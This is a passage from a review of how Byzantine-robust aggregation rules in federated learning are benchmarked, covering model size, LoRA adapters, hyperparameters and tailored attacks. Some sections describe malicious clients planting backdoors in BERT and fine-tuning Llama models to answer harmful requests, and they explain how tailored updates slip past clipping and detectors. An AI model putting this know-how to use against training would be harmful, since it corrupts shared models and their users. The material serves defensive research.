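Pre-aggregation reduces this spread, as González and colleagues note. A test on IID data may therefore show little benefit from it, even if it would help a great deal on unequal data. Tests on IID data can also hide differences between rules. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic experiment, five rules performed nearly the same on IID data but very differently on non-IID data.

### Larger models and uneven layers

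Most tests use small convolutional networks or ResNets. Bulyan was designed for cases where a few parameters are badly wrong but the overall distance is small, and this problem gets worse as models grow. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) add in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* that the layers of a network differ greatly in size. In one of their networks, which has only two convolutional layers, the first dense layer has about ten times as many parameters as the second convolutional layer. The dense layer therefore dominates the distances that Krum computes, whether or not it matters more to the model's accuracy.

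In the Min-Max attack, an attacker can shift a small layer further by changing only that layer. Suppose a model has one small layer and one layer ten times its size, and honest updates vary equally in all coordinates. If the attacker changes every coordinate, it can shift each by about one standard deviation before reaching the distance limit. If it changes only the small layer, it can shift each coordinate there by √11, or about 3.3, standard deviations within the same limit.

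García-Márquez and colleagues therefore apply the rule to each layer separately, so Krum can choose different clients for different layers. They also replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only directions, and clip updates to the median length to limit the size of an attack. In tests on four image datasets, these changes raised the accuracy of Krum, Bulyan and GeoMed by up to 16%. Their GeoMed is not the geometric median, as it selects the client update with the smallest total distance to the others. Krum may therefore do poorly on a large model because of how the software measures distance, and may do better when applied layer by layer.

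Changing the type of model can also change which rules work. Han and colleagues found Multi-Krum the most effective of three rules against random updates when ResNet-20 was trained on IID CIFAR-10 data. Under the same attack, it failed with a recurrent network trained on Shakespeare's plays. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose past updates point in similar directions, failed with a convolutional network on FEMNIST. Han and colleagues suggest that both rules excluded clients whose contributions were important in the first rounds. The dataset changed along with the model, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

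### Language models

The same team carried out early tests on language models in 2023. In one, ten clients trained BERT, a text model from 2018, to sort newsgroup posts by topic, and one client tried to plant a backdoor. In the other, seven clients, one of them Byzantine, trained Pythia-1B on biomedical questions. Multi-Krum reduced the damage in both tests, but it was the only rule they tried on these models, so the results can't be used to rank rules. Han and colleagues left out FoolsGold and similar rules because storing past updates of such large models takes too much memory.

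Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces this problem. Clients start from a pretrained model and leave each of its weight matrices W unchanged. They train only a correction of the form

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scale (unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter). For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, the two factors contain 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million. Clients send only the factors to the server.

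But the factors create a new difficulty for aggregation rules. If one client sends B = 1 and A = 1 and another sends B = −1 and A = −1, both propose the same correction, BA = 1. Averaging the factors separately gives B = 0 and A = 0, so the correction disappears. Distances between factors can also be a poor guide to distances between the models they produce. Clients that start each round from the same factors are unlikely to differ this much, but experimenters still have to decide whether a rule compares factors or products. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares clients by their products and then averages the factors.

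One paper compares three existing rules with its own method, using five honest clients and two malicious ones. The clients used LoRA to train Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (1.2 billion) to classify news articles or questions by topic. The table gives the accuracy of the three existing rules, averaged over 50 rounds.

| Rule | AG News, Qwen | AG News, Llama | Yahoo! Answers, Qwen | Yahoo! Answers, Llama |
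|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.7% | 89.2% | 54.1% | 62.5% |
| FoolsGold | 88.0% | 89.6% | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| FLTrust | 87.5% | 90.2% | 56.5% | 64.6% |

Multi-Krum came last in all four settings, but on AG News the other two rules swapped ranks when the model changed. On each dataset, the gap between first and last was about half as large with Llama as with Qwen. Li, Cai and colleagues give no results for plain averaging or for training without an attack, so readers cannot tell from the table whether any of these rules was worth using.

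In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-, BERT- and LLaMA-style models from scratch. They used 200 clients and sampled 20 per round. The malicious clients trained on random words in place of the correct ones. They measured perplexity, which is k for a model that guesses evenly among k tokens, so lower is better. When the malicious share of clients increased from 0% to 40%, the GPT-style model's perplexity on IID data rose by 28% under plain averaging, 36% under the trimmed mean, 18% under the median and 17% under Multi-Krum.

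The trimmed mean degraded more than the average it was meant to improve on. One possible reason is that the server set the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum to expect eight malicious clients out of 20 (40%), but a random sample contains more than eight in about two rounds out of five. The models had also learned little. Even without malicious clients, perplexity under the paper's own method was about 1,250, so these results may not apply to a pretrained model.

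### When malicious clients teach harmful answers

Other tests on language models measure safety. In Ye, Chai and colleagues' *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), malicious clients trained normally, but on examples in which the model answers harmful requests. Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and a residual-based rule each missed some malicious clients, and the updates of honest and malicious clients did not form separate clusters.

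In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested seven robust rules against this kind of attack on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Three of the ten clients were malicious. Honest clients trained on one of two collections of chatbot conversations (LMSYS-Chat or WildChat), and malicious clients trained on one of two harmful datasets (BeaverTails or MaliciousGen). The table shows the safety score for some of the rules, based on a check for harmful content in the model's answers to harmful requests. The LASA rule filters updates layer by layer.

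| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 90.8 | 90.6 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| Plain mean | 51.7 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 48.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 52.1 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 61.7 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| DnC | 60.0 | 58.3 | 48.7 | 43.1 |
| LASA | 61.7 | 56.7 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

None of the rules came close to restoring the model's original safety. Multi-Krum, DnC and LASA all beat plain averaging when the honest clients used LMSYS-Chat, but did worse than plain averaging when the honest clients used WildChat. Changing the harmful data did not reverse either result.

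Tao and colleagues conclude that traditional defences fail when clients train adapters, but their federation was also unusually difficult for these defences because the server sampled only three clients per round. Krum's guarantee requires at least five updates to tolerate one attacker, and in 18% of the possible samples at least two of the three clients are malicious. The same defences might do better if all ten clients took part. The results also provide little evidence about untargeted attacks, since the model's general helpfulness did not decline.

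Their own defence uses a simple classifier trained in advance on labelled honest and malicious updates, and it raised the safety score to between 79 and 93. A classifier trained with labels can find a small, consistent difference between the two groups that a distance rule misses because honest updates vary much more in other directions. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues' finding that the two groups don't form clusters.

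### Do rankings survive, and what would a proper test cost?

The evidence so far suggests that rankings of aggregation rules do not hold reliably from one experimental setup to another. Multi-Krum ranked last among the existing rules in one of the 2026 papers, degraded less than most in another, and went from better to worse than plain averaging within the third. But these papers also differ in their attacks, client numbers and scores. None of them tests the same rules, attacks and data division on both a small image network and a large pretrained model, so the effect of the model alone is still unknown.

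Vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, could provide a closer comparison. *TinyGuard* (2026) includes one with 22 million parameters, of which clients train 220,000 through LoRA. However, it tests this more modern model only on an easy dataset, Fashion-MNIST, under two simple attacks, sign flipping and scaled gradients.

Adapters have made tests on language models practical, though they still need powerful hardware. Han and colleagues used a server with eight 80 GB graphics cards, while Li, Cai and colleagues used a workstation with a single 96 GB card. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, one run with plain averaging took 2 hours and 35 minutes and 20.6 GB of graphics memory, and each client's update contained 3.41 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, ten such updates take up less than 70 MB, compared with 160 GB for ten full updates of an 8-billion-parameter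 model, so rules that need past updates are practical again.

The number of runs is now the larger obstacle. At that speed, the 144 runs in González and colleagues' small sample file would take about 15 days on one card, or about 52 days if all ten clients, rather than three, trained in every round.

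## How much do hyperparameters and the training algorithm change the verdict?

Any setting chosen for the training, the rule or the attack can change which rule performs best, even if the dataset, the model and the division of data stay the same. Training needs a learning rate, a batch size, a number of local steps and rounds, and sometimes momentum. A rule may need an estimate of f, a clipping radius, a bucket size or a number of updates to keep. Most attacks have a strength parameter.

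### FedSGD and FedAvg

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that FedSGD takes little computation per round but needs very many rounds to produce a good model. Khan and colleagues argue that the extra rounds give attackers more time. In the original FedRecover study, clients trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and the Fang attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. In Khan and colleagues' 50-round FedAvg runs, the attack lowered accuracy only from 98% to 96%.

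The comparison was not controlled, because Khan and colleagues tuned FedAvg for accuracy but took their FedSGD settings from earlier papers. Even without attackers, their FedSGD models performed poorly. On Fashion-MNIST, FedSGD reached 75.2% accuracy, even after they raised the published learning rate tenfold, while FedAvg reached 87%. On MNIST, their FedSGD model reached 92%, four points less than in the original study. A well-tuned FedSGD baseline might have withstood the attack better.

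The number of rounds cannot fully explain the difference between the two algorithms, because FedOpt was usually ahead even when both ran for equally long. Zhang and colleagues used 500 rounds for both on MNIST, with five local epochs per round under FedOpt, which in their setup works like FedAvg. They report accuracy averaged over all defences for eight attacks, each on IID and non-IID data, and FedOpt had the higher accuracy in 13 of these 16 cases.

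Convergence theory suggests another reason. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analysed training in which the server samples n̂ clients per round and assumes that at most f̂ of them are Byzantine. Their bound on the error that remains after long training is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat f}{\hat n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\right),$$

where K is the number of local steps, σ² is the noise in a gradient computed on a small batch, and ζ² measures how much the honest clients' true gradients differ. This error does not grow with the number of rounds. It shrinks with more local steps, because a client's update is roughly an average of K noisy gradients. If σ² = 16 and ζ² = 1, going from one local step to 16 cuts the bracket from 17 to 2. If the two values are swapped, it only falls from 17 to 16.06, so local steps should help much less when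 the clients' data differ strongly. The result also requires suitably small steps, since clients that take many large steps drift towards their own data.

### Attacks that reverse the comparison

Zhang and colleagues' results include a large exception to their claim that every attack on the updates does more damage under FedSGD. Under ALIE on IID MNIST data, average accuracy was 88.7% with FedSGD and 53.1% with FedOpt.

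Li and colleagues found an even clearer reversal with sign flipping on Fashion-MNIST. With FedSGD, the attack hardly affected any of their six rules, even when 30% of clients were malicious. With FedAvg and 20 local steps, it broke four of the six when 15% of clients were malicious, and DnC failed at 5%. By contrast, ALIE and Min-Max had large effects under FedSGD and small ones under FedAvg. The original tests of DnC and SignGuard used FedSGD, so they could not have revealed the weakness to sign flipping.

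Part of this result probably comes from Blades' version of sign flipping, in which malicious updates grow quickly with the number of local steps. In Zhang and colleagues' version, attackers only reverse a finished update, and the attack was weaker with FedOpt (81.4% average accuracy on IID MNIST) than with FedSGD (51.5%).

FedOpt's advantage comes partly from training more accurate models even without an attack. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with no attack, Zhang and colleagues' models reached 63% accuracy with FedSGD and about 73% with FedOpt. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by roughly 20 points with either algorithm, so FedOpt's higher accuracy under that attack is not evidence that it is more robust. Min-Max, however, lowered accuracy by 13 points with FedSGD and only about one point with FedOpt.

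The training algorithm can also reverse the ranking of two rules. With FedSGD on IID MNIST data, the median averaged 91.9% across the attacks on updates and SignGuard averaged 72.2%. With FedOpt, the median averaged 85.9% and SignGuard 95.5%.

### Momentum and batch size

With client momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$g_t=\mu\,g_{t-1}+(1-\mu)\,\nabla_t,$$

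where ∇_t is the new gradient and μ is the momentum coefficient. If the noise is independent from step to step and the true gradient changes slowly, this divides the variance of the noise by (1 + μ)/(1 − μ). The divisor is 19 for μ = 0.9 and 199 for μ = 0.99. A larger batch has a similar effect, since a batch 19 times as large also divides the variance by 19.

Momentum and large batches reduce noise, which brings the honest updates closer together. This helps every rule because malicious updates can't differ as much from honest ones without standing out. But neither method can remove differences caused by clients holding different data.

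By this estimate, the noise in honest updates varies widely across published MNIST tests. With momentum, the batches of 25 in the NNM experiments are about as noisy as batches of 475 without it, and the batches of 32 in Wang and colleagues' TQ tests are about as noisy as batches of almost 6,400. The Bulyan experiments used batches of 83, apparently without momentum, so their noise variance was about 77 times as high as in the TQ tests.

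Li and colleagues measured how momentum affects accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ALIE attack. They compared client momentum with server momentum, in which the server keeps a running average of the aggregation rule's outputs. The table shows accuracy with 20% malicious clients. ClippedClustering clips the updates and then filters them by clustering.

| Rule | No momentum | Server momentum | Client momentum |
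|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 73.5% | 59.9% | 85.9% |
| ClippedClustering | 73.2% | 41.5% | 83.1% |
| DnC | 68.6% | 50.0% | 83.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.7% | 41.3% | 81.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.9% | 14.3% | 52.2% |

Client momentum added between 10 and 24 points. DnC was about two points ahead of the trimmed mean whether both used client momentum or neither used momentum. But if a paper used client momentum only with the trimmed mean, the trimmed mean would appear to win by 13 points. The plain mean came first in every column, which is less surprising given that averaging dilutes ALIE's shift.

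Server momentum lowered the accuracy of all five rules. It acts after aggregation, so the updates the rule receives are as widely spread as before. Its running average also cancels random errors but preserves the attackers' bias, which points the same way in every round. With only 10% malicious clients, however, server momentum raised the accuracy of four rules by about two points while cutting the median rule's accuracy from 69% to 48%.

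Some rules are designed to work with momentum. *Byzantine Robust Optimizer* (2021), a project description from EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT), presents iterative clipping and client momentum as two parts of one method. The momentum is meant to counter attacks coordinated over several rounds, so a test of centered clipping without it leaves out part of the proposed method. Li and colleagues write that centered clipping could not match the other rules in their benchmark, but they omitted the detailed results for lack of space.

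### Privacy noise and exploding gradients

Differential privacy has the opposite effect to momentum, because it spreads the honest updates out. Clients add random noise to what they send so that nobody can learn much about any one person's data. A smaller privacy parameter ε (unrelated to the ε in IPM) means more privacy and more noise. Li and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST under ALIE. At ε = 100, the rules performed about as well as without the noise. At ε = 1, all of them fell to almost random guessing with only 10% malicious clients. A rule that passes a test without privacy noise may therefore fail in a federation that uses it.

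In another experiment by Li and colleagues, four of the six rules failed on Fashion-MNIST when 10% of the clients sent random noise, which is usually easy to filter. They found that the honest clients' gradients had become extremely large, which prevented the model from converging. They repeated the test with 20% malicious clients and two common remedies, gradient clipping (which limits the length of a gradient) and batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network). Both made training stable. Without these remedies, an experimenter could easily blame the rules for a failure that ordinary training practice prevents.

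### When the estimate of f is wrong

In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) worked out how much worse a rule can perform when it is given a wrong estimate, f̂, of the number of attackers.

If f̂ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose seven honest clients send values near 0, three attackers send 1,000, and the server sets f̂ = 2. The trimmed mean removes two of the attackers' values but averages the third with five honest ones, so the result is about 167. NNM has a similar problem because each of its averages covers n − f̂ updates, so it includes at least f − f̂ malicious ones.

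The theorem shows that some robust rules fail in this way, but not that all do. In the same example, Krum selects an honest update even with f̂ = 0. With that setting, it scores each update by its distances to its eight nearest neighbours. An honest client has two attackers among those eight, whereas an attacker has six honest clients, so the attackers' scores are about three times as high.

If f̂ is too high, the guarantee weakens gradually. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule designed to withstand f̂ attackers cannot have a κ below f̂/(n − f − f̂) when f attackers are present. With 17 clients and four attackers, this minimum rises from 0.44 for f̂ = 4 to 1.6 for f̂ = 8. They also show that Krum combined with NNM has a κ at most 84 times the minimum. This confirms how the error grows with f̂ but leaves a wide range for its actual size. They advise users to avoid underestimating f and to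 overestimate it as little as possible.

Wang and colleagues tested overestimation by setting f̂ to the largest value below half the number of clients. They report that the trimmed mean and Krum could then do poorly under some attacks, while TQ did about as well as with the true f. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with 25 clients, the largest estimate is 12. Removing 12 values from each end leaves only the median, so the median's results are also those of a trimmed mean with f̂ = 12. The table compares them with the ordinary trimmed mean's results when there are four attackers.

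| Attack | Trimmed mean, f̂ = 4 | Trimmed mean, f̂ = 12 (the median) |
|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| Mimic | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Label flipping | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Bit flipping | 62.0% | 63.4% |
| IPM | 46.8% | 51.2% |

Overestimating f lowers the trimmed mean's accuracy by nine points under ALIE but raises it by more than four under IPM, the most damaging attack with either value of f. The trimmed mean therefore has a better worst-case accuracy with the overestimate than with the true f, so the true f is not always the most favourable setting in a test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst vectors that attackers could send.

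TQ may tolerate a wrong estimate because f̂ affects only its radius, which is proportional to √((n − f̂)/f̂). With 20 clients, raising f̂ from 6 to 9 shortens the radius by 28% if the estimated spread stays the same. With the same change, the trimmed mean averages two values instead of eight.

When a server samples clients, f̂ can be wrong even if the total number of attackers is known. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round. Setting f̂ = 2 matches the average, but almost a third of samples contain three or more attackers. Even f̂ = 4, the largest value below half the sample, is too low in about one round in 40. Allouah and colleagues derive the sample size needed to keep the number of attackers at or below f̂ in every round with a chosen probability.

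### Default values on a new dataset

Centered clipping depends heavily on its radius τ. If τ is larger than every update's distance from the reference vector, the rule clips nothing and returns the plain mean. If τ is very small, honest clients can barely move the model. The right value depends on the typical length of an update, which changes with the model, the learning rate and the number of local steps. If the coordinates vary independently and equally, making a model 100 times larger makes these distances ten times longer. A radius that works for a small MNIST network may then clip almost every update from a larger one.

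Zhang and colleagues followed the settings in the original papers as closely as they could. Against attacks on updates, centered clipping averaged 66.8% on MNIST and 61.9% on CIFAR-10, less than five points above the plain mean on each. An overly large clipping radius would produce this pattern, but they did not vary the radius.

A rule can instead estimate its radius from the updates it receives. For TQ, Wang and colleagues estimate the variance by calculating each coordinate's median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their median) and adding up the squares. On MNIST, TQ performed about as well with this estimate as with the true value. The estimate is less than half of the true variance when the values are normally distributed and there are no attackers, so TQ does not seem to need a very accurate radius.

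A defence whose settings suit one task may not run at all on another. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST tests on non-IID data with FedSGD, FoolsGold averaged 81.1% under attacks on the updates, second only to FLTrust. It has no CIFAR-10 results because its runs ended in errors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to hyperparameters that did not adapt to the new task. DeepSight, a backdoor defence, has no CIFAR-10 results against poisoned data for the same reason. Both methods need their settings adjusted before they can be tested in these cases, so the missing results are not evidence that either is weak against attacks on CIFAR-10.

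Bucketing can fail because its default bucket size does not suit the number of attackers. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, four of the 20 clients were malicious. After bucketing, Krum requires 2f + 2 < n/s, where f is the number of attackers, n the number of clients and s the bucket size. Here that means 10 < 20/s, which is false for any s of two or more. Krum averaged 41.1% with bucketing and 60.2% without it. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST experiments, also with 20 clients, rules combined with bucketing similarly failed once there were more than four attackers. With buckets of two, five attackers can corrupt half of the ten averages.

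### Who may tune, and on what data?

Running every rule with one default favours rules with few parameters, even though it looks impartial. Centered clipping needs a radius and a number of passes, and a poor choice of either can make it look useless, whereas the coordinate-wise median has no parameters to set badly.

Tuning separately for each attack creates the opposite problem. Suppose a rule with a small radius reaches 90% accuracy under attack A and 40% under attack B, and with a large radius reaches 50% under A and 85% under B. An experimenter who picks the best radius for each attack would report 90% and 85%. In a real deployment, the operator has to choose a radius before knowing which attack is coming, so the worst result would be 40% with the small radius or 50% with the large one.

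Choosing settings by their accuracy on the test data also favors rules with more settings to try, because the best result is partly luck. If accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of five points and the settings make no real difference, the best of four runs will be about five points above the average, and the best of 16 almost nine. A rule with two parameters and four values for each gets 16 attempts, while the median gets one. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST tests with seven attackers, the median's accuracy under IPM varied by more than this example assumes, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points.

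Khan and colleagues avoided this problem on three of their image datasets by setting aside part of each client's data for validation. They pooled these parts to choose hyperparameters and reported accuracy on separate test data. This works in a simulation, but a real server cannot pool its clients' data. It could ask clients to report their validation accuracy, but malicious clients could lie.

Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for every defence, except that they lowered the learning rate for those that filter so strictly on non-IID data that training becomes slow. Adjusting the learning rate to the rule is reasonable, since a rule that keeps one update passes on much more noise than one that averages 40. But it is a form of tuning, and rules that kept the standard rate might also have improved with a different one.

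A fairer procedure gives every rule the same number of trial runs, including runs to choose the learning rate. The experimenter picks one configuration per rule on validation data and uses it against every attack in the final test, preferably including some attacks that were not used to pick it. Fixing the procedure in advance, as Malkani did for his hospital data, prevents the experimenter from adding trials when a favoured rule does badly. Blades can run such a search automatically, although the user still has to decide which data and attacks to use for choosing the best configuration.

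Giving every rule the same number of tuning runs can still favor rules with fewer hyperparameters. In a grid search, 16 runs can cover 16 values of one hyperparameter, but only four values each of two, or two values each of four. If a paper reports the results for every setting tried and identifies the one chosen, readers can see whether a rule works over a wide range or only at one carefully selected setting.

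## Is a fixed set of attacks enough to show robustness?

Most benchmarks run one list of attacks against every rule, and authors often call a rule robust if it keeps its accuracy against all of them. But an attack outside the list may do more damage, so the lowest accuracy in the test is only an upper limit on the rule's accuracy under the worst possible attack. How close that limit is to the true worst case depends on the list, and two papers from February 2025 differ on which attacks belong on it. Khan and colleagues call Gaussian noise, sign flipping and label flipping naive, and want attacks tailored to the rule under test. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against eight untargeted attacks on updates and concluded that noise and sign flipping were among the three most effective attacks.

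### Why noise and sign flipping ranked so high

The table shows the average accuracy under each attack. The averages cover all the defences, FedSGD and FedOpt, and IID and non-IID data.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Fang | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| IPM | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |
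| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| ALIE | 57.6% | 70.1% |

The overall ranking comes mainly from CIFAR-10. On MNIST, six of the attacks are within five points of one another, and noise does less damage than any of them.

An average over many defences favours attacks that ruin the weakest ones. On CIFAR-10, noise lowered average accuracy by 21 points. The result would be about the same if a third of the defences dropped to 10%, the level of random guessing, and the rest lost nothing. In that case, an attack that lowered accuracy by 15 points under every defence would rank below noise but be more dangerous to the other two thirds. This pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that noise and flipped signs mostly harm defences that look for outliers without also using a robust statistic or another reliable reference. In addition, six of their 17 defences are meant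 for poisoned data, mainly backdoors, and not for this kind of attack.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Noise can be the most damaging attack on average, but testing with noise reveals little about a rule that filters it out, because that rule's weakness shows only under the attack that damages it most.

ALIE ranked low on CIFAR-10 simply because the attack was weaker there than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 4 of the 20 clients (20%) were malicious, and for those numbers the standard formula gives a shift of only 0.16 standard deviations. On MNIST, 24 of the 50 clients (48%) were malicious, and the formula gives a shift of 1.43, about nine times as large. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small shift and recommend adjusting the shift by hand.

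Because the numbers differ, the table's two columns also do not isolate the effect of the dataset. With 24 attackers, Krum's guarantee requires at least 51 clients and Bulyan's requires at least 99, so part of the damage on MNIST comes from running rules with too few clients for their guarantees to hold.

Even on one dataset, averaging an attack's results can hide opposite outcomes. On IID MNIST data, average accuracy under Min-Sum was 87.9% with FedSGD and 91.0% with FedOpt. On non-IID data, where the attack's distance limit is looser, the averages were 26.0% with FedSGD and 24.5% with FedOpt, lower than under any other attack.

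Zhang and colleagues describe only the version of the Fang attack aimed at Krum, yet it ranked high, doing a lot of damage on average across all the defences. This counts against Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's statement that the attack has no noticeable impact unless the attacker knows the aggregation rule. However, the Fang attack too may have done most of its damage to the fragile defences.

Simple attacks are still in use. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), which presents a blockchain-based defence, uses label flipping as its Byzantine attack. Its results under attack were largely the same as without one, which it presents as evidence of resilience. Plain averaging got worse, so the attack had some effect, but a test in which most robust rules lose almost no performance can't show which of them is strongest.

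*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports label-flipping tests with 20% to 90% malicious clients, where each malicious client raises every label by one and turns 9 into 0. At 90%, almost all the clients agree on the wrong labels, and a server without clean data has no basis for favoring the minority that is right. Increasing the share of attackers makes the test harder but doesn't replace testing against a subtler attack.

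### What tailored attacks have done

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean against attackers who knew the rule. Stat-Opt is the Fang attack. Dyn-Opt, from the same family as Min-Max, searches in every round for the largest shift that will get past the rule. On Fashion-MNIST with the most unequal Dirichlet split, accuracy was 59% under Stat-Opt and 51% under Dyn-Opt, so a test with Stat-Opt alone would have missed eight of the 35 percentage points that the trimmed mean lost under Dyn-Opt.

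They also designed an attack on FLDetector, the defence that checks each client's update against a prediction. The attackers make the same prediction ĝ as the server and send

$$m=\hat g+p,$$

so their distance from the prediction is exactly the length of p. They set that length to the average prediction error over all clients. To the detector, a malicious client then looks about as predictable as an ordinary one. The direction of p is one of those used in Min-Max.

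Khan and colleagues tried this attack on four datasets, with two training algorithms and four proportions of malicious clients. On FEMNIST, FLDetector had already missed every malicious client even when the attack wasn't tailored to it. In the 24 settings on the other three datasets, it missed every malicious client in 12 and caught all of them in only two.

On MNIST with FedSGD and 20% malicious clients, it also removed 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones, which raised the malicious share of the remaining clients to 31%. These figures measure detection, and an update that escapes detection may still do little damage. To judge the consequences, Khan and colleagues set the detection errors by hand and measured how well FedRecover could repair a model. With 30% of honest clients and 30% of malicious clients misclassified, the repaired FEMNIST model reached 67% accuracy,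 compared with 82% before any attack.

### The 2024 attacks on newer rules

*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacks newer defences that had done well against earlier attacks. Its untargeted attack on centered clipping starts from an honest update and adds a perturbation with the opposite signs. The perturbation is as large as possible while keeping the whole vector within the clipping radius, so the server does not shorten it. The table shows accuracy with a radius of 10 and 20% malicious clients, when the attackers can see the honest updates.

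| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 66% |
| ALIE | 84% | 43% |
| Fang | 49% | 21% |
| Tailored, length up to 10 | 40% | 11% |
| Same formula, length up to 1,000 | 10% | 13% |

On Fashion-MNIST, centered clipping would have had a perfect score if ALIE had been the only attack tested. The ALIE attack may have been weak, since the standard formula gives a shift of only 0.25 for 10 attackers among 50 clients.

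The last row shows that the tailored attack was not the most damaging one. Designing it to avoid clipping made it weaker on Fashion-MNIST, because a vector that just fits inside the radius still contains the honest update from which the attacker built it. The server clips a much longer vector to the same length, but nearly all of what remains opposes training.

The result also depends on the radius. With a radius of 0.1, the Fashion-MNIST model reached 81% accuracy without an attack and at least 73% under every attack tested. A radius this small probably shortens honest updates as well, so a malicious client can't move the model further than an honest one can. On CIFAR-10, the model reached only 12% with the same radius, even without an attack. But Yang and colleagues kept the server's learning rate at 1, so the model could move by at most 0.1 per round. A higher learning rate might have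 made the small radius usable there too.

Yang and colleagues may have broken a simpler rule than the original centered clipping. As they describe it, the rule shortens updates measured from zero, whereas the original measures them from the previous aggregate and relies on client momentum. Separate evidence suggests that the fuller version is also vulnerable. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes centered clipping with a reference vector based on momentum. The rule failed completely on all three of the paper's datasets under ROP, an attack that uses the honest clients' momentum to choose a direction partly at right angles to it.

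Yang and colleagues' other attacks plant backdoors. Against FLAME, which clips updates and then groups them by angle, their backdoor worked on 95% of Fashion-MNIST test images with 10% malicious clients, compared with 1% for an existing attack. Against MDAM, which averages the n − f momentum vectors that lie closest together, their tailored backdoor worked on only 1% of Fashion-MNIST images with 10% malicious clients but on 99% with 20%.

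These results do not show that FLAME and MDAM fail against untargeted attacks. Yang and colleagues themselves report that an untargeted attack based on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's work completely failed against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector.

Clipping is also weak against backdoors. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that an adaptive attacker needs only one malicious client out of 20 to plant a backdoor on CIFAR-10 when the defense is norm bounding, which shortens updates above a fixed length. The attacker scales its update to that length. Lowering the limit enough to stop the attack would greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

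### What should the attacker know?

Papers that propose new rules often assume the strongest possible attacker. In *ProDiGy* (2025), the attackers know the rule and every honest update, and Parsa and colleagues assume that attackers have full knowledge of the system. This assumption makes a test harder only if the attacks use that knowledge. ALIE and IPM use the honest updates but are not adapted to the rule, and none of the attacks Parsa and colleagues list uses false losses.

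How much an attacker gains from seeing the honest updates depends on the aggregation rule. Yang and colleagues ran their attacks on centered clipping, FLAME and MDAM, first with the honest updates and then with estimates made from the malicious clients' own clean data. Against centered clipping on CIFAR-10, the tailored attack reduced accuracy to 11% with the honest updates and 10% with the estimates. Against MDAM on FEMNIST, with 10% malicious clients, the backdoor worked on 83% of images with the honest updates and 44% with the estimates.

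Labels such as "rule unknown" can also be misleading. In the version of the clipping attack that Yang and colleagues call agnostic, the attacker doesn't know the clipping radius but still uses a formula designed for clipping.

A server could try to keep its rule secret. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) concedes that attackers may identify a fixed secret rule by trying different attacks. In its method, the server therefore draws a rule at random in each round from Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

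Choosing the aggregation rule at random can reduce the damage an attacker does. Suppose attack A lowers accuracy by 40 points under Krum and 5 under the median, while attack B lowers it by 5 points under Krum and 30 under the median. An attacker who knows the rule can lower accuracy by 40 points under Krum or 30 under the median. If the server picks either rule with equal probability in each round, and the damage averages out, A lowers accuracy by 22.5 points and B by 17.5. An attacker who knows the two candidate rules will choose A. One who doesn't, and picks between A and B at random, will lower accuracy by 20 points on average.

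Most of the benefit in this example comes from the random choice, and secrecy adds only 2.5 points. Random choice can also increase the loss. If the median lost only 10 points under B, a server that always used the median would lose at most 10, but the mixture would still lose 22.5 under A.

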